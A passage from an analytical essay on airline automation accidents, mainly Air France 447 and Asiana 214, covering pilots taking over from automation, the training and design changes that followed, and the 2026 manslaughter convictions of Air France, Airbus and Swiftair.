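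Five of the nine crews that got a stall warning deliberately descended after it, one of them by 3,500 feet, so at least some took it seriously. The investigators separately reviewed statements by crews in 17 similar events, only two of which were also among the 13. They found that many of these crews had noticed the warning but tended to think it was inconsistent with the situation. The BEA does not say how many believed it. The crews in these 17 events also rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some said there were so many alarms that it was hard to choose a procedure, and others saw no need for this one because they had no doubt that the speeds were wrong.

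In the two reviews, crews who had been supervising often had trouble understanding the failure, as the out-of-the-loop explanation predicts. Contrary to the explanation, they did not often lose control. Supervising therefore cannot have been enough to cause the loss of flight 447. Neither can the A330's displays or Air France's way of dividing up the procedure, since some of these crews had the same displays and procedure. Flight 447 differed in that its pilot pulled the nose up and kept it there. The TAM crew of 2003 also pulled up, but pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded.

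Another crew reacted much as the pilots of flight 447 had, after a different failure. On 28 December 2014, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore as AirAsia flight 8501 stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people aboard. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, reported in 2015 that a fault in a system limiting rudder movement had set off the same alert four times. After the fourth, someone in the cockpit apparently reset the circuit breakers of the computers involved, which is not a procedure for use in flight. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls went into alternate law. The aircraft rolled to the left for about nine seconds, reaching 54 degrees of bank, before the copilot flying it responded. He then pulled back, and the aircraft climbed steeply from 32,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled.

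The AirAsia crew's trouble did not start with blocked speed probes, so this kind of accident can happen without false speed readings. The nine-second delay looks more like the slow response found in the laboratory than anything the Air France pilot did. But the crew had been working on the fault for some time and had probably caused the disconnection themselves, so it is hard to call them passive. Both flights had an abrupt takeover at high altitude, a change to alternate law, a roll that needed attention and a pilot who pulled back on the stick. That pattern suggests a missing skill at least as much as an effect of the hours spent supervising the automation.

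### Asiana 214: flying by hand with the speed left to automation

The pilot flying Asiana 214 seems at first to be the opposite of an operator who is out of the loop. He was flying by hand, and the trouble began with his own action, selecting flight level change. A person who has been watching passively for too long does not usually make that kind of error.

However, a pilot can be in the loop for one variable and out of it for another. The Asiana pilot was controlling pitch and believed that an automatic system was controlling speed. For speed, he was a supervisor, and so were the two pilots with him.

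Being busy with one task makes it harder to supervise another. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which volunteers had to detect failures in a system on a simulated flight deck. They detected over 70 percent when they did the task manually. They detected far fewer when automation took over that task and they also had to track a target and manage fuel by hand. The decline disappeared when they only had to supervise the automation. The volunteers were not pilots, but when they had the other tasks to do, their situation was close to the Asiana pilot's. Flying by hand probably made him less likely to notice that the speed was falling, even though it put him back in control of the flight path.

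The objection is that the Asiana pilot failed to check the airspeed mainly because he held a false belief about HOLD, and supervising that approach did not create the belief. A pilot who knew what HOLD did would still have had a reason to look at the airspeed, even if he had been just as busy and just as used to automation.

False beliefs and poor monitoring are compatible explanations here. The pilots thought they could leave the speed alone because of their false belief about the mode, and they didn't discover the mistake sooner because they were in the habit of leaving speed to the automation. Five seconds of attention to the airspeed at 300 feet would have exposed the mistake, whatever they believed about the mode. Their role as supervisors of the automation therefore explains the slow detection but not the original error.

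Four years earlier, another crew had lost speed on approach in a similar way without touching the controls. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly showed −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board explained in its 2010 report that the autothrottle responded to this value as it would just before touchdown, by moving the thrust levers to idle. The autopilot was using the other, working altimeter and kept raising the nose to stay on the glidepath while the speed fell. Because the aircraft had joined the glidepath from above, idle thrust looked normal at first. Nobody reacted to the falling speed until the stick shaker went off at about 460 feet. The aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people aboard.

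This accident resembled flight 214 in more than the loss of speed. The pilot flying was a trainee, the captain was his instructor and a third pilot sat behind them as a safety observer. The display showed the active mode, in this case with the word RETARD. The crew were also finishing a checklist late in the approach.

Unlike on flight 214, an instrument had failed on the Turkish flight, the autopilot was on and no pilot had selected the wrong mode. Yet both crews let the speed fall well below its target, so this kind of accident can happen without a pilot's mode error or hand-flying. On both flights, three pilots left the speed to an autothrottle that had stopped maintaining it, and the engines were at idle at a stage when idle did not immediately look wrong. This similarity is the best evidence from outside the laboratory that being out of the loop helps explain Asiana 214. However, it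 comes from only two accidents, and investigators know about both because they ended badly.

### Errors spread across people, displays and organisations

In *Pilot Error versus Sociotechnical Systems Failure* (2016), Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton reject the conclusion that the crew of flight 447 lost situation awareness. They argue that awareness is spread across the pilots, the cockpit and the aircraft's systems, each of which holds some of the information about the flight and passes it on, and that the three together lost awareness.

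On Air France 447, information existed in the aircraft but did not reach the people who needed it. The computers had evidence that the probes were blocked, but the pilots' display did not show it. One pilot's stick inputs were not conveyed to his colleague, and nobody gave the captain a clear account of the climb. Calling the pilots out of the loop describes the result of each failure but does not explain where the information was lost.

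In *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (2017), Nick Oliver, Thomas Calvard and Kristina Potočnik extend the analysis to organisations. They start from a paradox in safety research, that systems which are extremely safe in normal conditions can be vulnerable in unusual ones. Automation keeps an aircraft away from its limits, so pilots rarely experience flying near them, and over time they become less able to deal with disturbances. On flight 447, they argue, a fairly minor breach of one limit led to a cascade of other breaches, human and technical. They add that designers also have cognitive limits, and could hardly have foreseen how all these human and technical parts would interact.

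Endsley and Kiris's volunteers lost understanding within one session, but the out-of-the-loop problem can also develop over a longer period. Oliver and colleagues describe pilots, and an airline, that had been away from the edge of the flight envelope for years. This longer absence seems to explain Air France 447 better. An extra half hour of hand-flying before the storm belt would have given the pilot flying a better feel for the aircraft, but it would not have taught him to recover from a stall at 38,000 feet.

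The systems accounts are better at explaining why the loss of airspeed indications in cruise was dangerous for any crew than why this crew, out of all those that experienced it, lost the aircraft. Most of the faults they cite were also present on flights that landed safely, as the BEA's comparison cases show. They also tend to list many contributing factors without identifying which one would have made the most difference if changed. A complete account has to include the nose-up inputs, though it would be unfair to explain the accident by those inputs alone.

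### The takeovers nobody investigates

Researchers wrote about both accidents because the takeovers failed. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021), for instance, cites flight 447 together with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a lesson about operators who cannot retake control. A crew that lost its autopilot, held the nose steady for a minute and switched the autopilot back on would not prompt a comparable paper. The accidents can therefore show how a takeover goes wrong, but not how often it does, or whether crews who had been supervising automation fail more often than crews who had not.

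Collections of incidents have a similar problem. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study of NASA's database of voluntary safety reports, which found a probable failure of vigilance in 77 percent of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected. Because that figure covers only reported incidents already linked to over-reliance, it leaves out the flights on which pilots relied on the same automation and noticed problems in time.

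The same review treats phrases from accident reports, such as "total confusion", as signs that an operator had been out of the loop. But confusion after a takeover can have other causes, such as a display that omits the cause of the failure. If confusion counts as proof that the crew was out of the loop, being out of the loop can't also be used to explain the confusion.

The BEA's comparison cases correct some of this bias but have the opposite one. The investigators included only events for which they had crew reports, and a crew that died could not have filed one. The survival of all 13 crews is therefore unsurprising, as is that of the 17 crews in the other review.

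The two reviews cover 28 flights, counting the two events that appear in both only once. Adding TAM and flight 447 makes 30, and one of those was lost. The true loss rate was probably lower than one in 30, because fatal accidents always become known and some crews never report a minute of bad airspeed readings. So even when crews had been supervising for hours, were surprised by the failure and did not use the procedure, they usually landed uneventfully.

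That still doesn't show that supervising was harmless, because there is no comparison group of crews who were flying by hand when their probes iced up. For a better comparison, researchers could use the flight data that airlines routinely record to find every unplanned autopilot disconnection in cruise, including unreported ones, and measure how far each aircraft strayed in the next minute. They could then check whether the crews who strayed furthest had gone longest without touching the controls.

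## What was changed in training and design, and whether it works

Regulators, manufacturers and airlines made their changes without waiting for such a comparison. The BEA issued 41 safety recommendations after flight 447, and the NTSB issued 27 after flight 214. Many of these concern other matters, such as search and rescue or airport firefighting. The rest aim to prepare pilots to take over from automation, or to make takeovers rarer and easier to notice.

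| Failure | Remedy | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ice blocked all three speed probes (447) | Different probes, stricter icing standards | Adopted |
| Copilots had not trained for the failure in cruise (447) | Exercises in stalls, upsets and lost airspeed | Required in the US and Europe |
| Captain did not clearly name his relief (447) | Air France rule on who relieves the captain | Adopted in 2010 |
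| Pilots rarely flew by hand (214) | FAA guidance encouraging it | Voluntary |
| Autothrottle did not protect against low speed (214) | New 777 software | US deadline in April 2027 |
| Low-speed alert came late (214) | Low-energy alert for new designs | Open |

### Different probes

Air France had begun fitting a newer probe model just before the accident and finished replacing the old one on its A330s and A340s ten days after the accident. The newer model was the main solution for only about two months. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then banned the old model from these aircraft as a precaution and allowed the newer one in only one of the three positions. In August 2009 Air France put probes from another manufacturer, Goodrich, in the other two. By February 2010 it had also replaced the third, though it did not have to. Using only Goodrich probes gave up some of the protection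 that a mixture of makes gives against a weakness in one of them, so the airline presumably thought the Goodrich probe was better.

In 2011, EASA also proposed requiring speed probes on new designs to work in ice crystals. The FAA adopted a rule of this kind in 2014, and EASA did so in 2015.

EASA's test pilots used a simulator to reassess what happens when several probes block at once. They kept the existing rating of "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" on the regulators' scale. That rating is consistent with the BEA's comparison cases, in which every crew kept control. It also means the regulator was still relying on pilots to cope with the failure.

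Better probes help every crew, however tired or badly trained, but not when the autopilot disconnects for another reason, as it did on AirAsia 8501.

### Flight director, stall warning and backup speed

The BEA asked EASA to review when the flight director bars should reappear automatically. If pilots had to switch them back on, as they do with the autopilot, they would have a reason to check the mode. The BEA also wanted the bars to disappear, or to show a suitable pitch, whenever the stall warning sounds. Other requests concerned a dedicated message for failures such as blocked probes, a visual stall warning alongside the spoken one, and the rule that silences the warning below 60 knots.

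Most of these recommendations call for a regulator to study or review something, so EASA could carry them out in full without changing the cockpit.

The BEA also asked EASA and the FAA to evaluate whether airliners should have an angle-of-attack gauge. On flight 447, such a gauge could have shown more than 40 degrees, a clear sign of a stall. But if it followed the same validity rule as the stall warning, it would have gone blank for much of the fall.

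In December 2010 EASA told A330 and A340 crews who had lost their speed readings not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had looked right for 30 seconds. An autopilot using false speeds could pitch the aircraft abruptly, and two of the crews in the BEA's comparison cases had taken that risk. This early measure relied entirely on the pilots, and a crew under pressure can easily forget to wait.

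Airbus already offered a backup speed scale as an option on the A330. It shows a safe zone calculated from the angle of attack instead of a speed from the probes. Pilots can use it only below 25,000 feet and after switching off all three air-data sources, so it would not have helped flight 447 in cruise. The newer A350 can switch automatically to a calculated backup speed, so the crew does not have to diagnose the problem or make the switch.

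### Stall and upset training

Air France had prepared a new simulator session by the summer of 2009. Its pilots practised the unreliable-airspeed procedure in cruise as well as after take-off, flew at high altitude in alternate law and approached a stall until the warning sounded. The session covered nearly everything the two copilots had missed.

Manufacturers also rewrote the stall procedure. Pilots are now supposed to lower the nose first and add thrust as needed, instead of doing both at once. The change directly addresses the actions of flight 447's pilot flying, who applied full thrust and kept the nose up.

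In the United States, a rule published in November 2013 requires airline pilots to practise several manoeuvres by hand in a simulator every two years, including slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed, upset recovery and recovery from a full stall. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, partly because simulators needed better models of a stalled aircraft. Congress had ordered stall and upset training in 2010, after a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The captain of that flight had also pulled back on the controls when the stall warning activated.

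European airlines have had to include upset prevention and recovery in their regular training since 2016. Since December 2019, European student airline pilots have also taken a course with at least three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane, where they feel the forces of an upset that simulators reproduce badly.

The BEA also asked EASA for broader training, to ensure that pilots understood the mechanics of flight through practical exercises and practised in every version of the flight-control laws. A pilot who has watched a 3,000-foot climb in a simulator use up a third of the indicated airspeed will probably remember it better than one who has read about it.

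These requirements clearly fill a gap, but it is much less certain how well pilots will use the training when they have no warning. In the FAA's own test, most of the airline pilots did not follow the whole recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected.

### Can pilots train for surprise?

The BEA criticised the training of the time as repetitive and familiar, and asked EASA to bring surprise into simulator scenarios. It also asked that pilots learn to manage unexpected situations and acquire suitable automatic responses to them, two aims that are harder to reconcile than they look.

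An automatic response is fast, but it can be wrong for the situation. Flight 447's pilot flying may have responded at 38,000 feet with a technique he had learned for take-off. Landman, Groen and colleagues warn in *Keep Calm and Reframe* that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to act on reflex instead of analysing the situation. Drilling a reflex is therefore safe only if it suits nearly every situation that might trigger it. Lowering the nose at a stall warning comes close to meeting that standard, unlike pulling up.

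Regulators introduced this training before researchers knew much about how to do it. According to Landman's doctoral thesis, *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (2019), there was not enough scientific evidence on how best to train pilots for such situations.

One approach is to make practice less predictable. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested this in a simulator and found that pilots who trained on unpredictable and varied scenarios did better when they later faced a surprise. Landman told PsyPost that the experience can help pilots quickly revise their understanding of what is happening. The Air France exercise failed to produce this kind of transfer. The pilot flying had done that exercise only four months before the accident, so its narrow focus on take-off seems a better explanation than fading memory.

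Another approach is to teach pilots a short routine for the first moments of any emergency. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre developed one in research for EASA, in which pilots relax, observe and confirm. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2019) tested a similar routine called COOL, for "calm down, observe, outline, lead". Twelve pilots practised it and then faced four startling events in a simulated small twin-propeller aircraft. A study this small can show whether pilots are able to use the routine, but it can hardly show whether the routine prevents accidents.

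In a further test, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) found that only 18.4 percent of pilots applied the startle-management method they had learned. Many of them thought it did not suit the test scenario or everyday flying very well. The researchers concluded that airlines should evaluate both the method and how they teach it before adopting it.

The pilots' doubts are reasonable, because the value of a pause depends on the emergency. On flight 447, ten seconds spent observing would have done almost no harm and might have prevented the first pull, but on flight 214, ten seconds was most of the time left when the low-speed alert sounded. A pilot would have to judge whether there was time for the routine before starting it, and startled people are bad at judging that.

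Nobody has shown how long any of these benefits last. In the 1971 experiment on skill retention, pilots' memory for procedures faded within four months, whereas the US rule allows two years between sessions. Airline pilots fly between sessions, but they rarely encounter a stall or a total loss of airspeed. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* also favours training with varied and unexpected scenarios, but it lists basic questions for future research, including the effect of pilots' experience and how severe an event must be to startle them.

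### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana accident, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, after finding an increase in manual handling errors. In November 2022 it issued much longer guidance on managing the flight path, which covers hand-flying, monitoring and the use of automation together. Neither document is binding, and the FAA does not regulate how a Korean airline trains its pilots. The NTSB therefore asked Asiana directly to increase manual flying and to reinforce the rules on mode selections and callouts.

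Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's results suggest that frequent hand-flying would improve speed control on approach, so this remedy suits flight 214 reasonably well. It can do little for a crew in flight 447's position. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, airliners fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, so crews normally have to leave altitude control to the autopilot in cruise. They have to practice hand-flying at those heights in a simulator.

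### The 777's new software

After the Asiana 214 crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to require Boeing to improve its 777 training, including a demonstration of when the autothrottle does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the 777's automatic systems control airspeed.

The investigation found that the 777 fleet had too little protection against low speed, and Boeing responded with a software update, version 17B. According to the FAA (2022), the update gave the autothrottle wider authority and made the low-airspeed alert come earlier.

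The change, meant to prevent one kind of low-speed accident, also created a fault that made another kind possible. On one landing, the autothrottle had switched to idle mode, as it normally does near the ground, when the pilot decided to go around and pushed the thrust levers forward by hand. The autothrottle should have disconnected, but it stayed in idle mode and pulled the levers back when the pilot let go, so the aircraft lost speed during the go-around. Boeing corrected the fault in version 17C.

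For years, US airlines did not have to install any of these improvements. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) made version 17C, which includes the earlier ones, compulsory on 353 US-registered aircraft. The directive took effect on 23 April 2024 and gives operators 36 months, so the deadline is almost 14 years after the Asiana accident.

Boeing asked the FAA to remove the statement that the fleet had insufficient low-speed protection, arguing that version 17C addressed other problems. The FAA refused because it had never required the earlier updates that dealt with low speed. Two airlines wanted 48 months to comply for aircraft whose older computers cannot run the new software, and the FAA refused that too.

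Cost explains some of the resistance. Installing version 17C costs at most $13,395 per aircraft, but about 100 aircraft may need new computers at up to $762,500 each, a total of up to roughly $76 million. One cargo operator argued that nobody should have to replace working hardware to fix software. The FAA answered that the software was unsafe and that the old hardware could not run a safe version.

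### An alert for low energy

The NTSB also wanted airliners to have an alert designed for the approach that accounts for more than speed. At 120 knots, an aircraft with its engines at normal thrust can recover much sooner than one with its engines at idle, and both have less room to recover at 200 feet than at 2,000.

The FAA gave the task to a working group of specialists from industry, the main US pilots' union, NASA and the US and Canadian regulators. The group had already written two reports on low-airspeed alerts, the second in March 2013, four months before flight 214 crashed. Neither had led to a new operational requirement.

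The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) defines low energy as a state in which airspeed, together with height and thrust, is too low or becoming too low, and may become unsafe if nobody corrects it. The group proposed requiring every new airliner design to have a "timely low energy alert" for normal landings. The alert would have to work whether the pilots were flying by hand or using any combination of automatic systems. A manufacturer could also meet the requirement by combining the alert with automatic protection, such as a thrust increase.

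The group would require manufacturers to show that a crew of ordinary skill has time to notice the alert, understand it and act, allowing for how long the engines take to respond. Manufacturers would test this with the engines at idle, with and without speedbrakes. The group did not set a speed at which the alert must sound.

Flight 214 gives an idea of what an earlier alert could achieve. Suppose an alert had sounded five knots below the reference landing speed of 132 knots. The aircraft slowed through 127 knots, by interpolation, about 23 seconds before impact, at roughly 290 feet. The pilot monitoring pushed the thrust levers forward about four seconds after the real alert. With the same delay, he would have done so about 19 seconds before impact, well before a go-around became unlikely to succeed.

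An alert that also considered thrust could have sounded even earlier, at 500 feet, when the speed was exactly right but the engines were at idle. However, crews often idle the engines as they slow down on a normal approach, and if the alert sounded on many of those flights, pilots would learn to ignore it. The group therefore asked for tests in ordinary winds, gusts and turbulence to limit false alarms. It also urged the FAA to look at unstable approaches in general, since a crew that goes around at 500 feet never reaches the low-energy state.

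No member of the group dissented, and the FAA's advisory committee accepted the report unanimously in March 2021. The FAA's page for the *Low Energy Alerting Final Report* (2021) still lists the recommendation as "open". In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broad update of the same design standards. The changes listed in AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* range from emergency exits to propeller controls but do not include a low-energy alert.

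Even if the FAA adopts the rule, it will apply only to new designs and major changes to old ones. For aircraft already in service, a joint US industry and government programme asks airlines to fit low-airspeed alerts where practical. It does so because low energy and stalls played a part in 8 of 18 loss-of-control events it had studied, according to SKYbrary's *SE192* (2023), which lists the work as under way.

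### Fewer takeovers or better ones

The number of aircraft lost to a failure depends on how often the failure happens and how often crews mishandle it:

expected losses = number of takeovers × chance of losing control in each

Better design mainly reduces how often pilots have to take over, while training mainly reduces how often they fail when they do. The two rates are linked, because Bainbridge's argument implies that pilots who take over less often will do it worse.

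For blocked probes, this effect is unlikely to cancel the benefit. If better probes prevent nine out of ten cases, pilots would have to become ten times as likely to lose control in the remaining ones before the change did harm overall. Few pilots ever met the failure even with the old probes, so they had little practice to lose. Loss of practice is a greater concern for everyday tasks such as controlling speed on approach, where automation does what pilots would otherwise practise on every flight.

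Training can be changed faster than software: Air France changed its simulator sessions within months, while the 777 software will have taken almost 14 years to become compulsory. But airlines have to repeat training for as long as they operate the aircraft, and a lesson about one exception may not prepare pilots for the next. In August 2016 an Emirates 777 touched down at Dubai and its crew tried to go around. They pressed the switch that normally makes the autothrottle add thrust, but the switch does not work once the wheels are on the runway. The engines stayed at idle until it was too late, and the aircraft fell back onto the runway. Everyone aboard survived, but a firefighter died. A course on HOLD would not have taught that crew about the switch, though a habit of checking the engines after asking for thrust would have helped both them and the Asiana pilots.

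Accident statistics cannot show which strategy has worked better, because airlines changed their probes, procedures and training within the same few years and such accidents are very rare. If crashes like flight 447's happened on average once a decade, the chance of a decade without one would be e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, even if nothing had improved. The new probes also make training harder to judge, because fewer crews now face the failure that would test it.

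The evidence so far suggests that preventing a takeover is the more dependable remedy when engineers know the cause, and that an early alert is best when pilots don't know they have taken over. Training has to cover failures that nobody predicted, so its most useful part is probably the most general one, which teaches pilots to set a pitch and thrust known to be safe and then work out what is wrong. Doing this would probably have saved both flights, even if neither crew had ever found out what its automation was doing.

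## Who was held responsible, and what this suggests about supervising AI

After an air crash, safety investigators and criminal courts may examine the same evidence for different purposes. Investigators look for causes and recommend changes that could prevent another accident. Under the international rules they follow, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, their purpose is not to apportion blame or liability. A criminal court decides whether particular defendants committed an offence.

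Investigators can list a dozen contributing factors without showing that any of them was decisive. To win a manslaughter conviction in the Air France case, however, prosecutors had to prove that Airbus and Air France were negligent and that this negligence caused the crash, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

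### From acquittal to conviction

Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in August 2019, but appeal judges sent it to trial in May 2021 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). On 17 April 2023 a criminal court acquitted both companies. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

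Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal, but they appealed it ten days later. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that they wanted "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure" to play out. At the second trial, from September to November 2025, they asked for convictions and the maximum fine.

On 21 May 2026 the Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the legal maximum, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings. Reuters reported that the fine equals a few minutes of either company's revenue.

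"Solely and entirely" is much stronger than the wording in the Cour d'appel de Paris' own summary of the faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026). For each fault, the court found that the company had contributed indirectly but with certainty to the situation that made the deaths possible. In French law, ordinary negligence of this kind is enough to convict a company, but an individual who causes a death only indirectly must have committed a more serious fault. The two courts agreed that the companies had made mistakes, and differed mainly over whether the link to the crash was certain.

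### The six faults

| Company | Fault found by the court | What the court thought would otherwise have happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbus | No message explaining the failure in its first seconds | The crew could have responded correctly |
| Airbus | No new stall-recovery procedure before the accident | The crew could have responded correctly to the stall |
| Airbus | Rated the failure "major" instead of "hazardous" | The European regulator could have ordered changes or grounded the aircraft |
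| Airbus | Told airlines too little, too late | Airlines could have improved training sooner |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable training | The crew could have dealt with the failure |
| Air France | Made too little use of its crews' reports of similar incidents | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

The findings against Air France are well supported. Neither copilot had practised handling the failure at high altitude, and nine of the airline's captains had reported similar incidents in the year before the crash. The court found that the airline handled these reports badly and never set up a working process for learning from them. Air France prepared a suitable simulator session within months of the accident, so it could presumably have done so earlier.

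The finding about the rating is easier to dispute. The European regulator kept the same rating after the accident, when it knew 228 people had died. It is hard to see why Airbus should have known better beforehand, unless the regulator was wrong both before and after the accident.

It is harder to judge whether a better stall procedure would have helped. The court's experts considered the aircraft recoverable at 35,000 feet. The BEA thought that some 20 seconds after the aircraft fell back through that height, only an exceptional crew might have saved it. A better procedure also helps only pilots who realise they are in a stall. But the pilot flying did carry out the thrust half of the old procedure, so a procedure that began with lowering the nose might have changed what he did.

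The companies' lawyers argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident and had broken any link between it and earlier corporate mistakes. The court said the case file did not support this argument. Presiding judge Sylvie Madec said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". She also called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", AFP reports.

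That phrase seems at odds with the many crews who lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, but a small risk adds up when a failure keeps recurring. Suppose a crew had a one-in-100 chance of losing the aircraft each time. After 70 such failures, the chance of at least one loss would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.51

Most crews survived the failure, so it was usually manageable, but their survival does not show that the companies could safely rely on pilots to handle it.

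### The companies' replies and the further appeal

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* describes as France's highest court for criminal matters. The court reviews how judges applied the law and does not hear the evidence again, but if it annuls the ruling, it can order a new trial. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that a third hearing of all the evidence was possible. The convictions are not final, and the appeal could take years.

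Airbus objects in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and prosecutors' arguments at those stages. Airbus does not mention there that prosecutors asked for a conviction at the appeal trial. Air France said its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", which is true, although appeal judges had already overturned the 2019 dismissal.

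In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL, a civil party to the case, welcomed the verdict and said the accident could not be reduced to an isolated human error. Daniele Lamy, whose son died on the flight and who leads the victims' association, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. Analysts quoted by Reuters doubted that the ruling would change regulators' views of the crash.

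### Swiftair and the 2014 Air Algérie crash

Four months later another Paris court convicted an airline over a stall in cruise. Air Algérie flight 5017, an MD-83 owned and flown by the Spanish airline Swiftair, crashed in northern Mali on 24 July 2014, killing all 116 people aboard.

The MD-83's autothrottle limits thrust according to the engine pressure ratio, or EPR:

EPR = pressure at the engine's outlet / pressure at its inlet

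If a blocked inlet sensor reads 10 percent too low, the EPR comes out 11 percent too high, and the engine appears to be producing more thrust than it is. Ice crystals probably blocked the sensors on flight 5017. According to the investigators' interim findings, reported by Insurance Journal (2015), the crew had apparently not switched on the engines' anti-icing system, which would have heated the sensors with hot air.

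SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014* describes what followed. The autothrottle held thrust below the level needed to stay at 31,000 feet. The autopilot kept the altitude by raising the nose, and over more than five minutes the aircraft slowed from Mach 0.775 to Mach 0.561. The pilots were avoiding a storm and having trouble reaching air traffic control, and they did not react to the falling speed, the stick shaker or the stall warning. The autopilot stayed on for 25 seconds after the stick shaker began, still commanding the nose up. When the crew took over, the angle of attack was 25 degrees, and they mostly pulled back on the controls.

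Flight 5017's unnoticed loss of speed resembles Asiana 214, and the nose-up response to the stall resembles Air France 447. Citizen Digital's *Mali jet crash report urges better training, systems* also notes the similarity to the Air France accident. But the plane's voice recorder was faulty and yielded nothing useful, so investigators could not fully explain what the crew did.

On 28 September 2026 the court found Swiftair guilty of manslaughter and fined it €225,000. The captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check, and the crew had missed refresher flights required after a period of inactivity, according to *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026), an Al Jazeera report carried by Dominican Republic Post. The court held that negligence in training had certainly ("de façon certaine") contributed to the accident, according to allAfrica's *Crash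 du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). Both pilots were experienced, with about 13,000 and 7,000 flying hours, so the fault lay in their recent preparation.

Swiftair said it had followed safety regulations and that the trial should not have taken place, because a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. It had ten days to appeal. A representative of the victims' families accused the airline of trying to shift the blame to the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing.

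The safety investigation gives some support to the complaints about the aircraft. It listed four contributing factors:

- an anti-icing procedure that did not suit this kind of sensor blockage
- too little information for airlines about what a blockage would do
- stall warnings that came late in cruise
- an autopilot that could go on raising the nose after the aircraft had stalled

None of these concerns Swiftair's training. But the Paris proceedings concerned only Swiftair (Studio Tamani, *Crash du vol Air Algérie AH5017 au Mali*, 2026), so the conviction does not mean that training mattered more than design. In the Air France case, the manufacturer was also on trial, and the court attributed more faults to it than to the airline.

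### Asiana: crew error and a suspended route

The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause of flight 214's crash and listed the autothrottle's complexity only as a contributing factor. This ranking affects public opinion more than court cases, because US law bars the NTSB's conclusions about cause from civil suits for damages.

The main official penalty in South Korea fell on the airline. In November 2014 the transport ministry ordered Asiana to suspend its flights between Seoul and San Francisco for 45 days. The ministry had halved the penalty from 90 days because the cabin crew's work in the evacuation had limited the harm. Asiana challenged the order until October 2019, when South Korea's Supreme Court upheld it. The airline served the suspension in March and April 2020, when the pandemic had already emptied most international flights.

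The order did not apply to Boeing. The NTSB's criticism of the 777's design and manuals led to recommendations, which have no legal force unless a regulator acts on them.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can protect an automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, the person nearest to it takes the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control, and the technology keeps its reputation. An earlier account of the idea, Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), calls Air France 447 the clearest example.

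Elish's evidence is how people described the crash, and she does not claim to have found new causes. The BEA's 2012 report discussed training, system feedback and the crew's response, but American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's story, for instance, did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known about icing in the speed probes and that airlines were beginning to replace them. Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 article promising that the Airbus A320's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

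She also finds the pattern in rules. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Automation has since taken over much of the control, but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". Under certification standards, an autopilot has worked correctly if it disconnects and gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the takeover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Roger Cox's remark that the 777's automation "worked exactly as designed" on flight 214 fits this pattern, although he went on to criticise the design.

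Operators are not always blamed for accidents with automation. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly in the first days after a widely reported accident, when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

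### Does the 2026 ruling contradict Elish?

The idea of a moral crumple zone does not correctly predict who was convicted in the Air France case. The court blamed the two companies and rejected the argument that only the pilots were at fault. Its complaint about the missing failure message also concerned the cockpit's design, which a moral crumple zone is supposed to shield from blame. Swiftair's conviction contradicts the prediction too.

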